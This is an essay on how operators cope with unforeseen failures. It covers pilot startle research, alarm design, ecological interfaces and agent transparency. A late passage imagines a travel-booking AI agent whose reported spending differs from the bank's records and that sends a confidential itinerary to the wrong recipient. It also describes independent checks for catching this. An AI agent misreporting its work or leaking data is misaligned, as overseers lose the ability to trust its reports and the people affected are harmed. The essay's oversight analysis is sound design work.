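Time pressure and uncertainty can keep people from using what they know. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. A Dutch experiment tested this with 20 airline pilots who had just had refresher training. Each recovered from two simulated stalls, in which the wings lose lift, one expected and one unexpected. They followed the recovery procedure less closely when the stall was unexpected. Their heart rates did not differ significantly, which suggests that being unprepared impaired their performance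 more than being alarmed did. All 20 also tried to level the wings immediately, contrary to the procedure, even when they knew the stall was coming. Designers should find out what people do instinctively in the first seconds and, where possible, make that action harmless.

Startle and surprise have a smaller effect on speed than accident stories suggest. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots fly eight scenarios, six of which contained a failure or a shock such as a lightning strike. The pilots also listened to spoken digits and clicked a button once for odd digits and twice for even ones. Each extra point on a five-point startle scale was associated with a delay of 49 milliseconds, so the full range of the scale adds only about a fifth of a second. Surprise had no significant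 effect on speed once the analysis controlled for startle and differences between scenarios, and neither startle nor surprise significantly changed accuracy.

A fifth of a second hardly matters to an operator who has minutes to act, but the clicking task measured how quickly pilots could sort digits, which requires no new frame. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their events may have been too simple to demand much reframing. In older laboratory work that Richard Thackray reviewed for the FAA, startle could impair information processing for 17 to 60 seconds.

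Pausing to think can help people handle a surprise, but the timing matters. In a third Dutch experiment, 12 pilots learned a four-step checklist for startling events: relax, call out the basic flight readings, identify the problem, and make a plan. Another 12 had the same training without the checklist. The checklist group planned further ahead and made more decisions proactively, but they seemed to respond less well at first and tended to start the checklist too early. A support system that prompts people to stop and think should therefore wait until the aircraft or plant is stable. It would be better still if the aircraft or plant could keep itself stable while they think.

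### Narrowed attention and the first diagnosis

Stress tends to pull attention towards whatever seems most threatening and away from plans and background information. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* describes how people can then focus on confirming a wrong frame, or understanding of the situation, when they should be looking for other evidence. Conflicting or ambiguous cues, which automation surprises tend to produce, make this more likely.

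Expectations can change how people read even a simple instrument. In two experiments, one in a simulator and one in flight, researchers led non-pilots to expect a particular tilt of the aircraft and then asked them to level it using the artificial horizon. When the instrument contradicted the expectation, some people misread it and rolled the wrong way, and a few took a very long time to correct the mistake. Trained pilots may do better, but the task was far simpler than diagnosing a failing system.

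Fixation therefore makes people look fast at first, because they diagnose and act early, but they lose the time later. Suppose a first diagnosis takes 2 minutes and is right 80% of the time, and an operator with a wrong one persists for another 10 minutes before giving it up. The average is 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 minutes. A cross-check that takes everyone 1 minute but cuts the wasted time to 3 minutes lowers the average only slightly, to 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.6 minutes. But the operators whose first diagnosis was wrong now finish in 6 minutes instead of 12, which is soon enough to avoid a harm that would occur at minute 10.

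A check on an operator's diagnosis has to look for evidence against it. An interface could list what else should be true if the diagnosis is right, and mark anything that isn't. It should do the same for its own suggestions, because people also tend to follow automated diagnoses too readily.

Alerts that just name a fault do only part of this job. As noted earlier, crews have become better at handling failures in simple systems. In a thesis on airliner failures, Perez Gago (2025) found that alert messages seemed to help with two of these, hydraulics and electrics. Crews still responded poorly to failures of instruments, navigation and automatic flight, as in a 1990s study, and alerts made no substantial difference there. Other differences between newer and older aircraft may have contributed, but the pattern makes sense. A crew that reads "Hydraulic pump failed" knows most of what it needs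 to know, but a crew that reads about a faulty sensor must still work out which other systems are acting on bad data.

### Limited working memory

Working memory is the small, short-term store in which people hold and combine information. Experts work around its limits by grouping many details into one meaningful unit. A chess master can take in a whole position at a glance, but only if the position could plausibly occur in a real game. Similarly, the readings during a novel failure no longer form a familiar pattern, so the operator has to hold them in mind one by one. Stress further reduces working memory capacity and makes it harder to switch between complex tasks.

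The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of how little spare capacity pilots have while handling a problem. During a normal take-off, pilots' accuracy at sorting the digits fell by 2 percentage points from their baseline on the runway. When an engine failed and they had to keep the aircraft straight by hand, it fell by 30 points, and their correct answers took almost half a second longer than at baseline. The lightning strike, which the pilots rated as the most startling event, lowered accuracy by only 5 points, so handling a problem seems to use far more capacity than being startled does.

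Diagnosis makes heavy demands on working memory. An operator weighing three possible causes against four gauges must track 12 predictions and remember what the crew has already tried. People who lose track waste time repeating tests, or forget a result and rule out the correct cause.

NASA faces an extreme version of the problem. McTigue, Parisi and colleagues note in *Extreme Problem Solving* that more than 80 specialists on the ground are available to help when something breaks on the International Space Station. A crew of about four on the way to Mars would have to deal with urgent faults alone, because a message could take 20 minutes each way. McTigue and colleagues think such a crew will need, among other aids, help generating hypotheses and a way to record the steps taken and their outcomes without burdening the crew. Such a record would also be useful in a control room, partly because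 the next shift would not have to start again.

### Practising for events that do not follow the script

Training is the usual answer to all these limits, but its results depend heavily on how predictable it is. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a simulator study by Steve Casner of NASA and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. In the study, 18 active Boeing 747 pilots all responded correctly to emergencies presented just as they had practised them. When the same emergencies came up in circumstances that differed from training, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. They had the skills but often failed to recognise when to use them, and Geven pointed out that ordinary drills never let pilots practise that recognition.

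The Delft experiment with the drifting airspeed reading mainly tested whether less predictable practice would help. Each of the 20 pilots flew 14 short practice runs with engine or rudder failures in an unfamiliar light twin-engined aircraft. Ten flew them in a mixed order, with varied timing, wind and failed side, and were told beforehand only that something would go wrong. The other ten repeated near-identical runs in blocks and knew in advance what would fail and what to do. Both groups then faced a new combination of failures, in which the right engine lost most of its power on take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect.

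In this situation, adding power on the good engine makes the aircraft roll, and the controls cannot stop the roll at low speed. The pilot therefore has to land fast or with little throttle, which neither group had practised.

| Result in the final test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
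| Lost control | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at the critical speed | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |

Pilots who had varied practice took about as long to identify the engine failure as those in the predictable group, but they better understood how it would affect the landing. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to losing roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse.

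Varied practice did not produce a general ability to handle surprises, however. The two groups did not differ significantly on the drifting airspeed reading, which had nothing to do with the principles they had practised. The groups were also small, and the test came soon after only half an hour of practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last. For designers, the results of Casner and colleagues also suggest that if participants in a display test know which fault is coming, the test provides little evidence of how the display will work when they don't.

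### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 was climbing out of Singapore when its crew heard two bangs. In its 2013 final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced them to an oil fire in the inner left engine that had caused a turbine disc to burst. Pieces of the disc tore through the left wing and cut bundles of wiring (about 650 wires, according to the Flight Safety Foundation). One piece also cut wires under the fuselage that backed up some of those in the wing.

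The main display filled with warnings, and no checklist covered the combination of problems the crew faced. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* lists some of them: the crew had no working slats (panels on the front of the wing that help the aircraft fly slowly), only partial control of roll, no automatic thrust or automatic landing, and multiple messages about the brakes, the fuel and the aircraft's balance.

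The crew first decided how to gain time, choosing to hold where they were rather than return at once or climb. The autopilot still worked, so they left it flying a circuit near the airport and spent 50 minutes going through the procedures for each message. Two check captains and a second officer had joined the usual two pilots, which gave the crew more memory and attention than most have. They then tested how the aircraft handled before landing it safely.

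During those handling checks, the crew switched from asking what had broken to asking what the aircraft could still do. Gene Kranz, the flight director during the Apollo 13 emergency in 1970, had similarly told mission control to "figure out what's working, and work with that for a safe return". The question suits a crew with limited working memory because a safe landing depends on a few capabilities, such as steering, slowing down and stopping, however many faults there are.

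Holding was still risky because fuel was leaking from the damaged wing throughout. It worked because the aircraft stayed controllable for longer than the crew needed. If a fire had been spreading, landing immediately would have been better, and the crew could not have known everything about the damage when they decided.

Simulator evidence also suggests that extra time helps only crews who use it. Woltjer and colleagues gave Boeing 747 crews a bird strike that stopped one engine and damaged two others, and industry experts scored each crew on seven desirable actions in managing the engines. Two crews that made time for themselves and alternated between assessing and acting scored 71% and 57%. A crew that discussed the engines at length without acting scored 29%. But another crew with adequate time also scored 29%, and one that acted quickly with little discussion scored 57%. With so few crews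 and such a coarse score, these results are illustrations more than proof, but they suggest that alternating between assessing and acting matters at least as much as having more time.

The A380's display showed a procedure for each fault, but the crew had to work out the aircraft's overall condition themselves. They managed it with five pilots and 50 minutes. A crew of two with less time would need the display to show which functions remain, which of those no longer have a backup, and roughly how long the aircraft can safely wait.

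## Alarms and displays for problems nobody foresaw

Each message on the A380's display described a fault that an engineer had anticipated. Most alarms work this way. Someone picks a measurement, sets a limit short of the unsafe value, and decides what the operator should do when the reading crosses that limit. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. An alarm designed this way can be excellent at catching the faults its designer anticipated, but whether it reacts to any other fault is partly luck.

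### How many alarms are true

An alarm that seldom makes a mistake can still be wrong most of the times it sounds, because faults are rare and normal minutes are plentiful. Write p for the chance that a fault is present in a given minute, d for the chance that the alarm sounds if there is a fault, and f for the chance that it sounds if there is none. Then:

share of alarms that are true = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

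Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 minutes, and the alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal minutes. In 100,000 minutes, or about ten weeks, the alarm sounds in 99 of the 100 minutes with a fault and in 999 of the 99,900 normal minutes. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are true.

| Change to the alarm | Share of alarms that are true | Faulty minutes missed, out of 100 |
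| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9% | 1 |
| Perfect detection | 9% | 0 |
| False alarms cut to 0.1% | 50% | 1 |
| Stricter limit: false alarms 0.1%, detection 90% | 47% | 10 |
| Two independent sensors must agree | 91% | 2 |

Better detection barely changes the share of alarms that are false, because almost all the false alarms come from normal minutes. A stricter limit helps a lot but misses more faults. Requiring two sensors to agree looks like the best option here, but the calculation assumes that their errors are unrelated, and a lightning strike or a failure in a shared power supply can upset both at once.

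The IChemE Safety Centre warns that people who receive many needless alarms stop believing them and get into the habit of ignoring them. This is understandable if ten alarms in eleven are false, but the operator will then also be slow to react to the real one.

### Alarm floods

Alarms can also overwhelm an operator when they are all true. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and about five hours later part of the plant exploded. An outlet valve had stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not leave. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

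*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists the excessive number of alarms among the failings, along with control-panel graphics that gave no overview of the process. It also lists poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, so better alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

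The process industries now have limits on alarm rates. The IChemE Safety Centre gives these figures for large plants with a central control room:

| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when the rate passes ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, the final rate was about 25 times the rate that starts a flood. The average of one alarm in ten minutes is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes per alarm to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading start to recover.

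The upper limit has weaker support. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) traces it to a 1999 guide from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, and notes that people questioned whether the limit was appropriate. Reising, Downs and Bayn concluded in 2004 that it fits the limits of human cognition. But the trade magazine Chemical Engineering says operators can keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes only if the alarms are simple and the period is short. The guide is still in use and is now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024).

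A plant can also meet the 1% target and still spend 87 hours a year in alarm flood. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, so they probably need the most help during those 87 hours.

Engineers can reduce alarm floods by removing alarms that repeat needlessly, filtering out those that flicker on and off, and reserving high priority for about 5% of alarms. They can also stop giving a cause and its effects similar priority, a common flaw that makes the one useful alarm hard to find. When a flood still occurs, operators tend to abandon the alarms and look for the cause by other means, and how well they do depends on the rest of the display.

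### Warning that a limit is near

One kind of alarm covers more than the faults on a list. It reports how close the system is to running out of capacity, whatever the reason. For a controller that is working harder and harder, a simple estimate is:

time left = (maximum effort − present effort) / rate of increase

A water heater at 60% of full power, climbing by 10 percentage points a minute, will reach its maximum in 4 minutes. An ordinary alarm set at 90% would sound with only 1 minute left. A warning that estimates the time remaining, and sounds when it falls below 10 minutes, would sound at once. If the power were climbing by only 1 point a minute, the ordinary alarm would leave 10 minutes, the same as the warning, so the estimate helps most when trouble develops quickly.

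Nobody has to foresee why the heater is working harder. The supply may have turned cold, scale may have built up on the heating element, or the tank may be leaking. The warning would have helped with the silent compensation described earlier, in which an autopilot or controller hides a growing problem until it reaches its limit. But it doesn't tell the operator the cause, and it covers only the margins that someone decided to measure. It can also be erratic, because small fluctuations in a reading produce large swings in its estimated rate. Averaging over several minutes steadies the estimate but delays the warning, so the operator loses some of the time it was meant to provide.

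### Showing the operator what should be true

Vicente and Rasmussen divide events into three classes. Familiar events are ones operators meet often. Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, and designers have prepared a procedure or an automatic response for them. Unanticipated events are new to both operators and designers, so operators have to improvise.

Designers have usually decided what to display by listing events and working out what information each one requires. This method leaves out whatever an unlisted event would require. Ecological interface design starts instead from what must be true while the system is working properly. For example, water that enters a tank must either leave it or stay in it, and a given amount of heat warms a given amount of water by a known number of degrees. Vicente and Rasmussen call such relationships constraints and describe a fault as something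 that breaks at least one of them.

To see that a constraint has been broken, the operator needs the value of every variable in it. Nobody can know beforehand which constraint will break, so the display has to cover every constraint relevant to the system's goals. An ecological interface can therefore help with a fault that its designer never imagined. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge, however, that operators may still miss or misread the information displayed.

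The idea grew out of accident research at the Risø laboratory in Denmark. Naikar (2011) recounts in *Cognitive Work Analysis* that Rasmussen's group reviewed 29 nuclear cases and 100 air transport cases in the 1960s. The group attributed about three-quarters of these to human error, which arose when people met unfamiliar situations. In nearly all of these cases, people could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system.

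Operators in conventional control rooms often could not tell what had gone wrong, even with plenty of instruments, because each gauge reported one sensor. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, illustrate the problem with a person who has to tie a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms. The person cannot see the shoe and has only 15 gauges, which give the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. Even with all these positions, the person would find it very hard to tell that a lace had snapped.

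The alternative has no standard look. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like* (2018), written by someone who helped develop the approach, describes it as a process for exploring a field of work in the hope of finding representations that help people think about complex problems.

### A tank and a heater, level by level

The main tool for that exploration is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at several levels, from its purpose down to its parts. Vicente and Rasmussen use five levels for industrial processes. In the example below, a small plant supplies warm water to a dairy.

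| Level | What it describes | In the warm-water plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Deliver 10 litres a minute at 40 degrees |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Water in equals water out plus any change in storage, and the same for heat |
| Generalised function | What the system has to do | Move, store and heat water |
| Physical function | What the components do and how they connect | A pump, two valves, a 500-litre tank and a 25-kilowatt heater |
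| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | The outlet valve is under the tank, behind a grey panel |

Going down a level shows how something is done, and going up shows why. For example, the plant heats water (generalised function) with a heater (physical function) to keep the energy balance right (abstract function), so that the dairy gets water at 40 degrees (functional purpose).

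These links save effort when something goes wrong. A technician mending a television can first work out which function has failed, such as the power supply, and then look only at the parts that serve it. The Risø group recorded six professional technicians tracing faults in electronic equipment and found that they worked in this way. They shifted between considering the purpose of the whole device and the state of single components, and they usually looked at smaller pieces as they moved towards the physical levels.

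A conventional display of the warm-water plant would cover the physical function level well, with a diagram of the pump, valves, tank and heater and a number beside each. It would probably also show the temperature of the water going to the dairy, but it would most likely leave out the balances in between.

### A leak with no alarm

Suppose the tank starts to leak 1 litre a minute. One automatic controller opens the inlet valve wider to keep the water level steady, and another turns up the heater to keep the temperature steady. The incoming water is at 15 degrees.

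| Reading | Before the leak | During the leak | Alarm limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflow, litres a minute | 10 | 11 | Above 15 |
| Outflow to the dairy, litres a minute | 10 | 10 | Below 8 |
| Water in the tank, litres | 500 | 500 | Below 450 |
| Water temperature, degrees | 40 | 40 | Below 37 |
| Heater power, kilowatts | 17.5 | 19.3 | Above 24 |

No reading comes near its limit, so no alarm sounds. The dairy gets its water and the operator has no reason to worry. But the readings do not fit together, because the mass balance requires that:

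inflow − outflow = change in the amount of water stored

The left side is 11 − 10 = 1 litre a minute, so the tank should be filling. It isn't, so 1 litre a minute must be leaving by a route with no meter. The energy balance supports this. The heater supplies 19.3 kilowatts and the water going to the dairy carries away 17.5. The other 1.8 kilowatts should be warming the tank, but its temperature is constant. Heating 1 litre of water a minute from 15 to 40 degrees takes about 1.8 kilowatts, so the unmetered flow accounts for the difference.

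The operator should not have to do this arithmetic. A display could draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. If the bars are equal, the line is vertical and the level should hold. During the leak, the line leans towards "filling" while the water level beside it stays the same. The operator can see the contradiction without having anticipated a leak.

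The two balances also help narrow down the cause. If the inflow meter were reading 1 litre too high, the mass balance would show the same gap, but the heater would still be using 17.5 kilowatts. A faulty outflow meter is harder to rule out. If the dairy were drawing 11 litres a minute and the meter showed 10, every number in the table would be the same as with a leak. Someone would have to test the meter or look under the tank.

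A designer who has thought of the mass balance could put an alarm on the gap, which would be sensible in a plant this simple. Vicente and Rasmussen note that control engineers have built systems that compare a model of the plant with its readings, then diagnose and correct the fault automatically. Vicente and Rasmussen instead leave the diagnosis to the operator, which makes most sense when several faults could produce the same gap and the operator can get evidence that the software lacks.

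At Milford Haven, an operator checking the outlet valve would have found that the control system showed it as open. A balance comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out could have shown liquid building up despite that reading, provided that the flow meters were working.

### Tests with nuclear operators

Naikar reviewed experiments on ecological interfaces in several fields and found that people generally did better with them than with existing displays on complex or non-routine tasks, and no worse on routine ones. The content of the display seems to matter as well as its graphics, because people still did better with the ecological information when both displays showed only text and numbers, and performance improved as designers added information from the higher levels of the hierarchy. Most of this evidence comes from industrial processes, many of them small simulations, and each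 of the other fields had only one or two experiments.

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports the most realistic nuclear test, which put six licensed crews from a working plant in a full simulator of that plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern only the six turbine operators.

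The researchers compared three types of display. The traditional one was a computer version of the plant's original wall panels. The advanced one kept the same diagrams and added small trend graphs and other graphics. The ecological one showed mass and energy information in forms derived from the design method. All three had the same alarms, and operators with the ecological display could still call up traditional screens for the rest of the plant.

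Each crew trained for six hours on the first day and another hour on the second, then worked through six scenarios. Three had faults that plant procedures could resolve, and three had unfamiliar faults that the procedures did not cover. In each scenario, the crew monitored the plant for 5 to 10 minutes before the first alarm, then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the problem. An expert watched and awarded points for actions that matched a solution prepared in advance. The analysis then adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators found the work.

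| Type of fault | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered by procedures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Not covered by procedures | Ecological display better | No clear difference |

The type of display made no significant difference on average across all conditions (p = 0.41). But the pattern in the table, a three-way interaction between display, type of fault and phase, was significant (F(2,9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores.

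The ecological display's only advantage came when it would be most useful, while an unforeseen problem was developing and no alarm had sounded. In terms of the time budget, the display helped operators notice the problem and perhaps begin to understand it. The theory also predicted better performance after the alarm, when operators had to solve the unfamiliar problem, but Lau and colleagues did not find this. Perhaps the alarm removed the advantage by alerting every operator that something was wrong. The operators had also used the traditional layout for years and the ecological one for about a day.

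The experiment produced 72 scores across 12 conditions, and six scores per average is few for such a detailed finding. The expert who awarded the points could presumably see which display was in use. The faults were also "unanticipated" only in a limited sense, because the experimenters had to know each one well enough to write a model answer for it.

An experiment published in 2022 tested the approach on nuclear operators again, this time measuring situation awareness, or how well they knew what was going on. Their awareness during unexpected events was significantly higher with the ecological interface than with a traditional or an improved conventional one. This experiment also had only six operators, and awareness is only part of handling an unexpected event. Together, the two studies make it fairly plausible that ecological displays help nuclear operators spot unforeseen trouble, but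 they provide much less evidence about whether operators then fix it any faster.

### Aircraft and cars

Operators of moving vehicles usually have less use for a diagnosis. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, point out that pilots with a mechanical failure reconfigure the aircraft, manage what still works and find somewhere to land, leaving the repair to mechanics. They therefore mostly need to see the constraints on where the aircraft can go.

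Energy is one example. An aircraft's total energy is the sum of its energy of height and its energy of speed. The throttle changes the total, while the control column trades one kind for the other. A pilot who pulls up and lets the speed fall from 100 to 80 metres a second gains about 180 metres of height, but the climb cannot continue unless the engines can supply the energy. Van Paassen and colleagues describe a display that shows the steepest climb the aircraft can sustain, drawn against the terrain ahead. A pilot can then see whether the aircraft will clear a ridge or is only using up its speed.

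Keeping aircraft apart is another. Suppose two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles from each other. The display works out which speeds and headings would break this rule, in four steps:

1. Subtract the other aircraft's velocity from one's own, which gives the motion of one's own aircraft relative to the other.
2. Draw a 5-mile circle around the other aircraft and two lines from one's own position that just touch it. A relative motion pointing between these lines leads to a conflict.
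3. Shift this wedge by the other aircraft's velocity, so that it covers the actual speeds and headings to avoid.
4. Add the slowest and fastest speeds at which one's own aircraft can fly.

Each side of the wedge makes an angle with the centre line, and the sine of that angle is the required separation divided by the distance. For a separation of 5 miles at a distance of 40 miles, the sine is 5/40 and the angle is about 7 degrees. If the two aircraft are flying straight at each other at the same speed, each degree that one of them turns changes the relative direction by half a degree, so the pilot has to turn a little over 14 degrees left or right. Slowing down would not help, because the relative motion would still point straight at the other aircraft. On the screen, the tip of the pilot's speed arrow is inside the wedge, and the pilot needs to pick a heading and speed that move it outside.

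The usual alternative is software that calculates a solution and tells the pilot to turn. That is quicker to follow, but a pilot who sees a storm to the left needs to know whether a right turn would also work. In experiments with the wedge display, van Paassen and colleagues found that pilots usually used it to understand the conflict before reacting. In a comparison with command-only displays, pilots preferred the extra insight.

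The wedge also depends on assumptions about how an aircraft turns. Early versions assumed that it could turn instantly, so a heading chosen just outside the wedge could still lead to a conflict. Later versions allow for the time a normal turn takes. If unforeseen damage forced a pilot to turn much more gently than usual, the display would again show some unsafe headings as safe.

Operators may not retain the understanding they gain from such a display once it is removed. *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control* describes an experiment in which 16 students learned to resolve conflicts either with an ecological display or through instruction. In a final session on ordinary radar, the two groups did not differ significantly in overall performance. Observations suggested that the students trained with the display reflected more and acted later, which occasionally let them solve conflicts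 of a new kind.

For cars, the corresponding idea predates the design method. The psychologist James Gibson described a "field of safe travel", the area ahead that a car can enter without hitting anything, which must be longer than the car's stopping distance. A remote operator's screen could show both the field and the stopping distance over the video from a robotaxi. At 10 metres a second, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, and on a slippery road with half the grip it needs 20. The display would be as useful for a fire hose or a fallen tree as for another car, provided the sensors detected the obstacle.

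### Faulty sensors, costly analysis and crowded screens

Ecological interfaces are more than three decades old but still uncommon in industry, partly for good reasons. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2015) acknowledge in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* that their own designs and other people's have raised usability concerns.

Dependence on sensors is probably the most serious technical problem. The display can show the warm-water tank's mass balance only if both flows have meters. If each meter can be wrong by 0.2 litres a minute, the display may show a gap of up to 0.4 litres a minute when there is no leak, so operators will learn to ignore small gaps and will miss small leaks. Naikar lists missing, noisy and failed sensors among the problems researchers still have to resolve.

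A false reading also tends to break a constraint, which gives the operator a chance to catch it. On a panel of separate gauges, it looks like any other number. Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2016) found in *Ecological Interface Design: Sensor Failure Diagnosis in Air Traffic Control* that an added display feature improved the detection of sensor failures, especially in complex traffic. Controllers also have to judge automated advice that may be based on unreliable data, as Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ecological interface design: supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice*. Showing broken constraints only partly answers the objection, however. As the outflow meter showed, a broken balance can reveal that something is wrong but not whether the plant or the meter is at fault.

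The analysis also takes a lot of work. Naikar says the method is hard to learn and to do well, and considers this an obstacle to its wider use. Even the experts at Delft who designed the wedge display needed several rounds of analysis, prototypes and tests. The effort is easier to justify for a company that can reuse the result across many identical vehicles or plants than for a one-off installation. Adding a few constraints to an existing display takes less work, and van Paassen and colleagues recommend this for cockpits anyway, because pilots already know the current instruments and regulators have approved them. Adding a mass balance to an ordinary tank diagram, for example, would give operators some of the benefit. But the display would leave out any constraints the designer skipped, so it could be expected to help with unforeseen faults only in the parts of the system that had been analysed.

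Showing every relevant constraint can also fill a screen. Van Paassen and colleagues discuss an aircraft separation display whose shapes seemed too complex to be usable. Their best remedy was to combine views. Some air traffic controllers who saw the wedge in a separate window were confused about which aircraft it belonged to, and drawing it on the traffic map worked better. Baber, Morar and McCabe (2019), in *Ecological interface design, the proximity compatibility principle*, compared two ecological interfaces for managing road traffic. One also followed the principle that information people use together should appear close together. People completed the whole task significantly faster with that interface because they gathered the information sooner. The layout therefore needs its own testing, since a good analysis of constraints can still produce a poor screen.

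### Does a learned system have constraints to draw?

Engineers can write down an equation for the conservation of mass in a tank, but nobody has a comparable equation for what a neural network that learned to drive from examples will do at the next junction. An ecological interface might therefore seem to have nothing to display about the network.

A vehicle's constraints, such as its stopping distance, come from the road and the car, and are the same whether the driver is a person, a set of hand-written rules or a neural network. A remote operator who can see that a robotaxi's planned path runs beyond the area where it can safely stop therefore has good reason to intervene, even without knowing how the network chose the path.

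A software agent's work can include quantities that must balance, even though the agent has no stopping distance. The abstract function level covers flows of information and value as well as mass and energy. Suppose an agent is booking travel for a team with a budget of $2,000. The money spent plus the money left must equal $2,000, and every charge should match one booking and one traveller. If the agent reports $1,400 of bookings and the bank shows charges of $1,750, then $350 is unexplained. The cause might be a duplicate booking, a hidden fee or fraud, and the display exposes the gap in each case. The display must get the charges from the bank rather than the agent, because an agent that is mistaken about its bookings will probably be mistaken in its own accounts too.

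This approach fails when the agent does something harmful that keeps every balance intact. It might book a hotel within budget and for the right person but in the wrong city, or send a confidential itinerary to a client. A designer can add rules about destinations and recipients, but they will cover only the mistakes that someone thought of, which is the same weakness that alarms have. Constraints also do little to help operators predict what the system will do, because a learned system may still choose among thousands of permitted actions for reasons the operator cannot see.

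Borst and colleagues expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers focus on whether a display supports "productive thinking". By that standard, a budget ledger or a stopping distance is worth displaying for a learned system, even though it covers only part of what can go wrong. For other problems, operators need some account of what the machine has detected and what actions it has planned.

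## Finding out what the system is doing, and answering its questions

An operator can find out what an autonomous system has detected and what it plans to do only if designers provide a display or a way to ask. Sometimes the system needs information from the operator, as when a robotaxi's software cannot determine whether a stopped vehicle is about to move. Either exchange can fail even when the sender has the needed information, because the message may leave it out or arrive too late to use.

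### What it is doing, why, and what it expects

Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness divides knowing what is going on into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) lists some practical questions for people overseeing a machine. Is it working? Is it getting good data? Is it within its programmed limits? Will its actions meet the operator's goals?

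At the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned the three levels into a model of what a machine's display should contain, known as the SAT model. By transparency they mean how well an interface lets an operator grasp the machine's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Here is how a screen based on the model might look for a hypothetical drone searching for people after a flood:

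| Level | Question it answers | On the screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What is it doing? | Flying along the river to search the campsite, then returning to base |
| 2 | Why? | The campsite register lists 12 people. The wind is too strong for the shorter route over the ridge |
| 3 | What does it expect? | Arrival in 4 minutes. 80% chance of finishing the search before the battery runs low. The wind forecast is two hours old |

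Suppose the operator has just heard that all the campers left by bus. The operator would need Level 2 to see that the drone is relying on an out-of-date register, because searching a campsite looks sensible from Level 1 alone.

Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels don't have to build on each other. Chen, Procci and colleagues suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short. If the drone is about to cross a helicopter's path, the operator needs to know the drone's route and where it will be in a minute, and can ask about the campsite later.

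A display can cover all three levels without showing whether the data are good or whether the machine is within its limits. Those gaps matter most in unforeseen events, when the display may clearly explain a bad plan. The age of the wind forecast helps the operator judge the forecast, but nothing on this screen shows whether the drone's software has ever encountered floating debris.

Transparency is meant to make operators' trust match the machine's reliability, so a good display should lower trust in an unreliable machine. Chen, Procci and colleagues therefore sort the operator's decisions by whether the machine was right. Accepting good advice is proper use, rejecting good advice is disuse, and accepting bad advice is misuse. They count rejecting bad advice but replacing it with another bad plan as a separate kind of error.

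### What more information does for operators

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended a first- and second-choice plan for each mission. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, so anyone who always followed its advice would have been right 62.5% of the time.

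Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not. In earlier research, people performed better with more transparency but worked harder and took longer. Transparency should help with the kind of mistakes the agent made in this experiment, because the operator could check the agent's plan against facts from elsewhere. If the operator and the agent lack the same fact, seeing the agent's reasons will help less.

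*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a later experiment on a similar task, had even more favourable results. With high transparency, people used the automation more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload than with low transparency.

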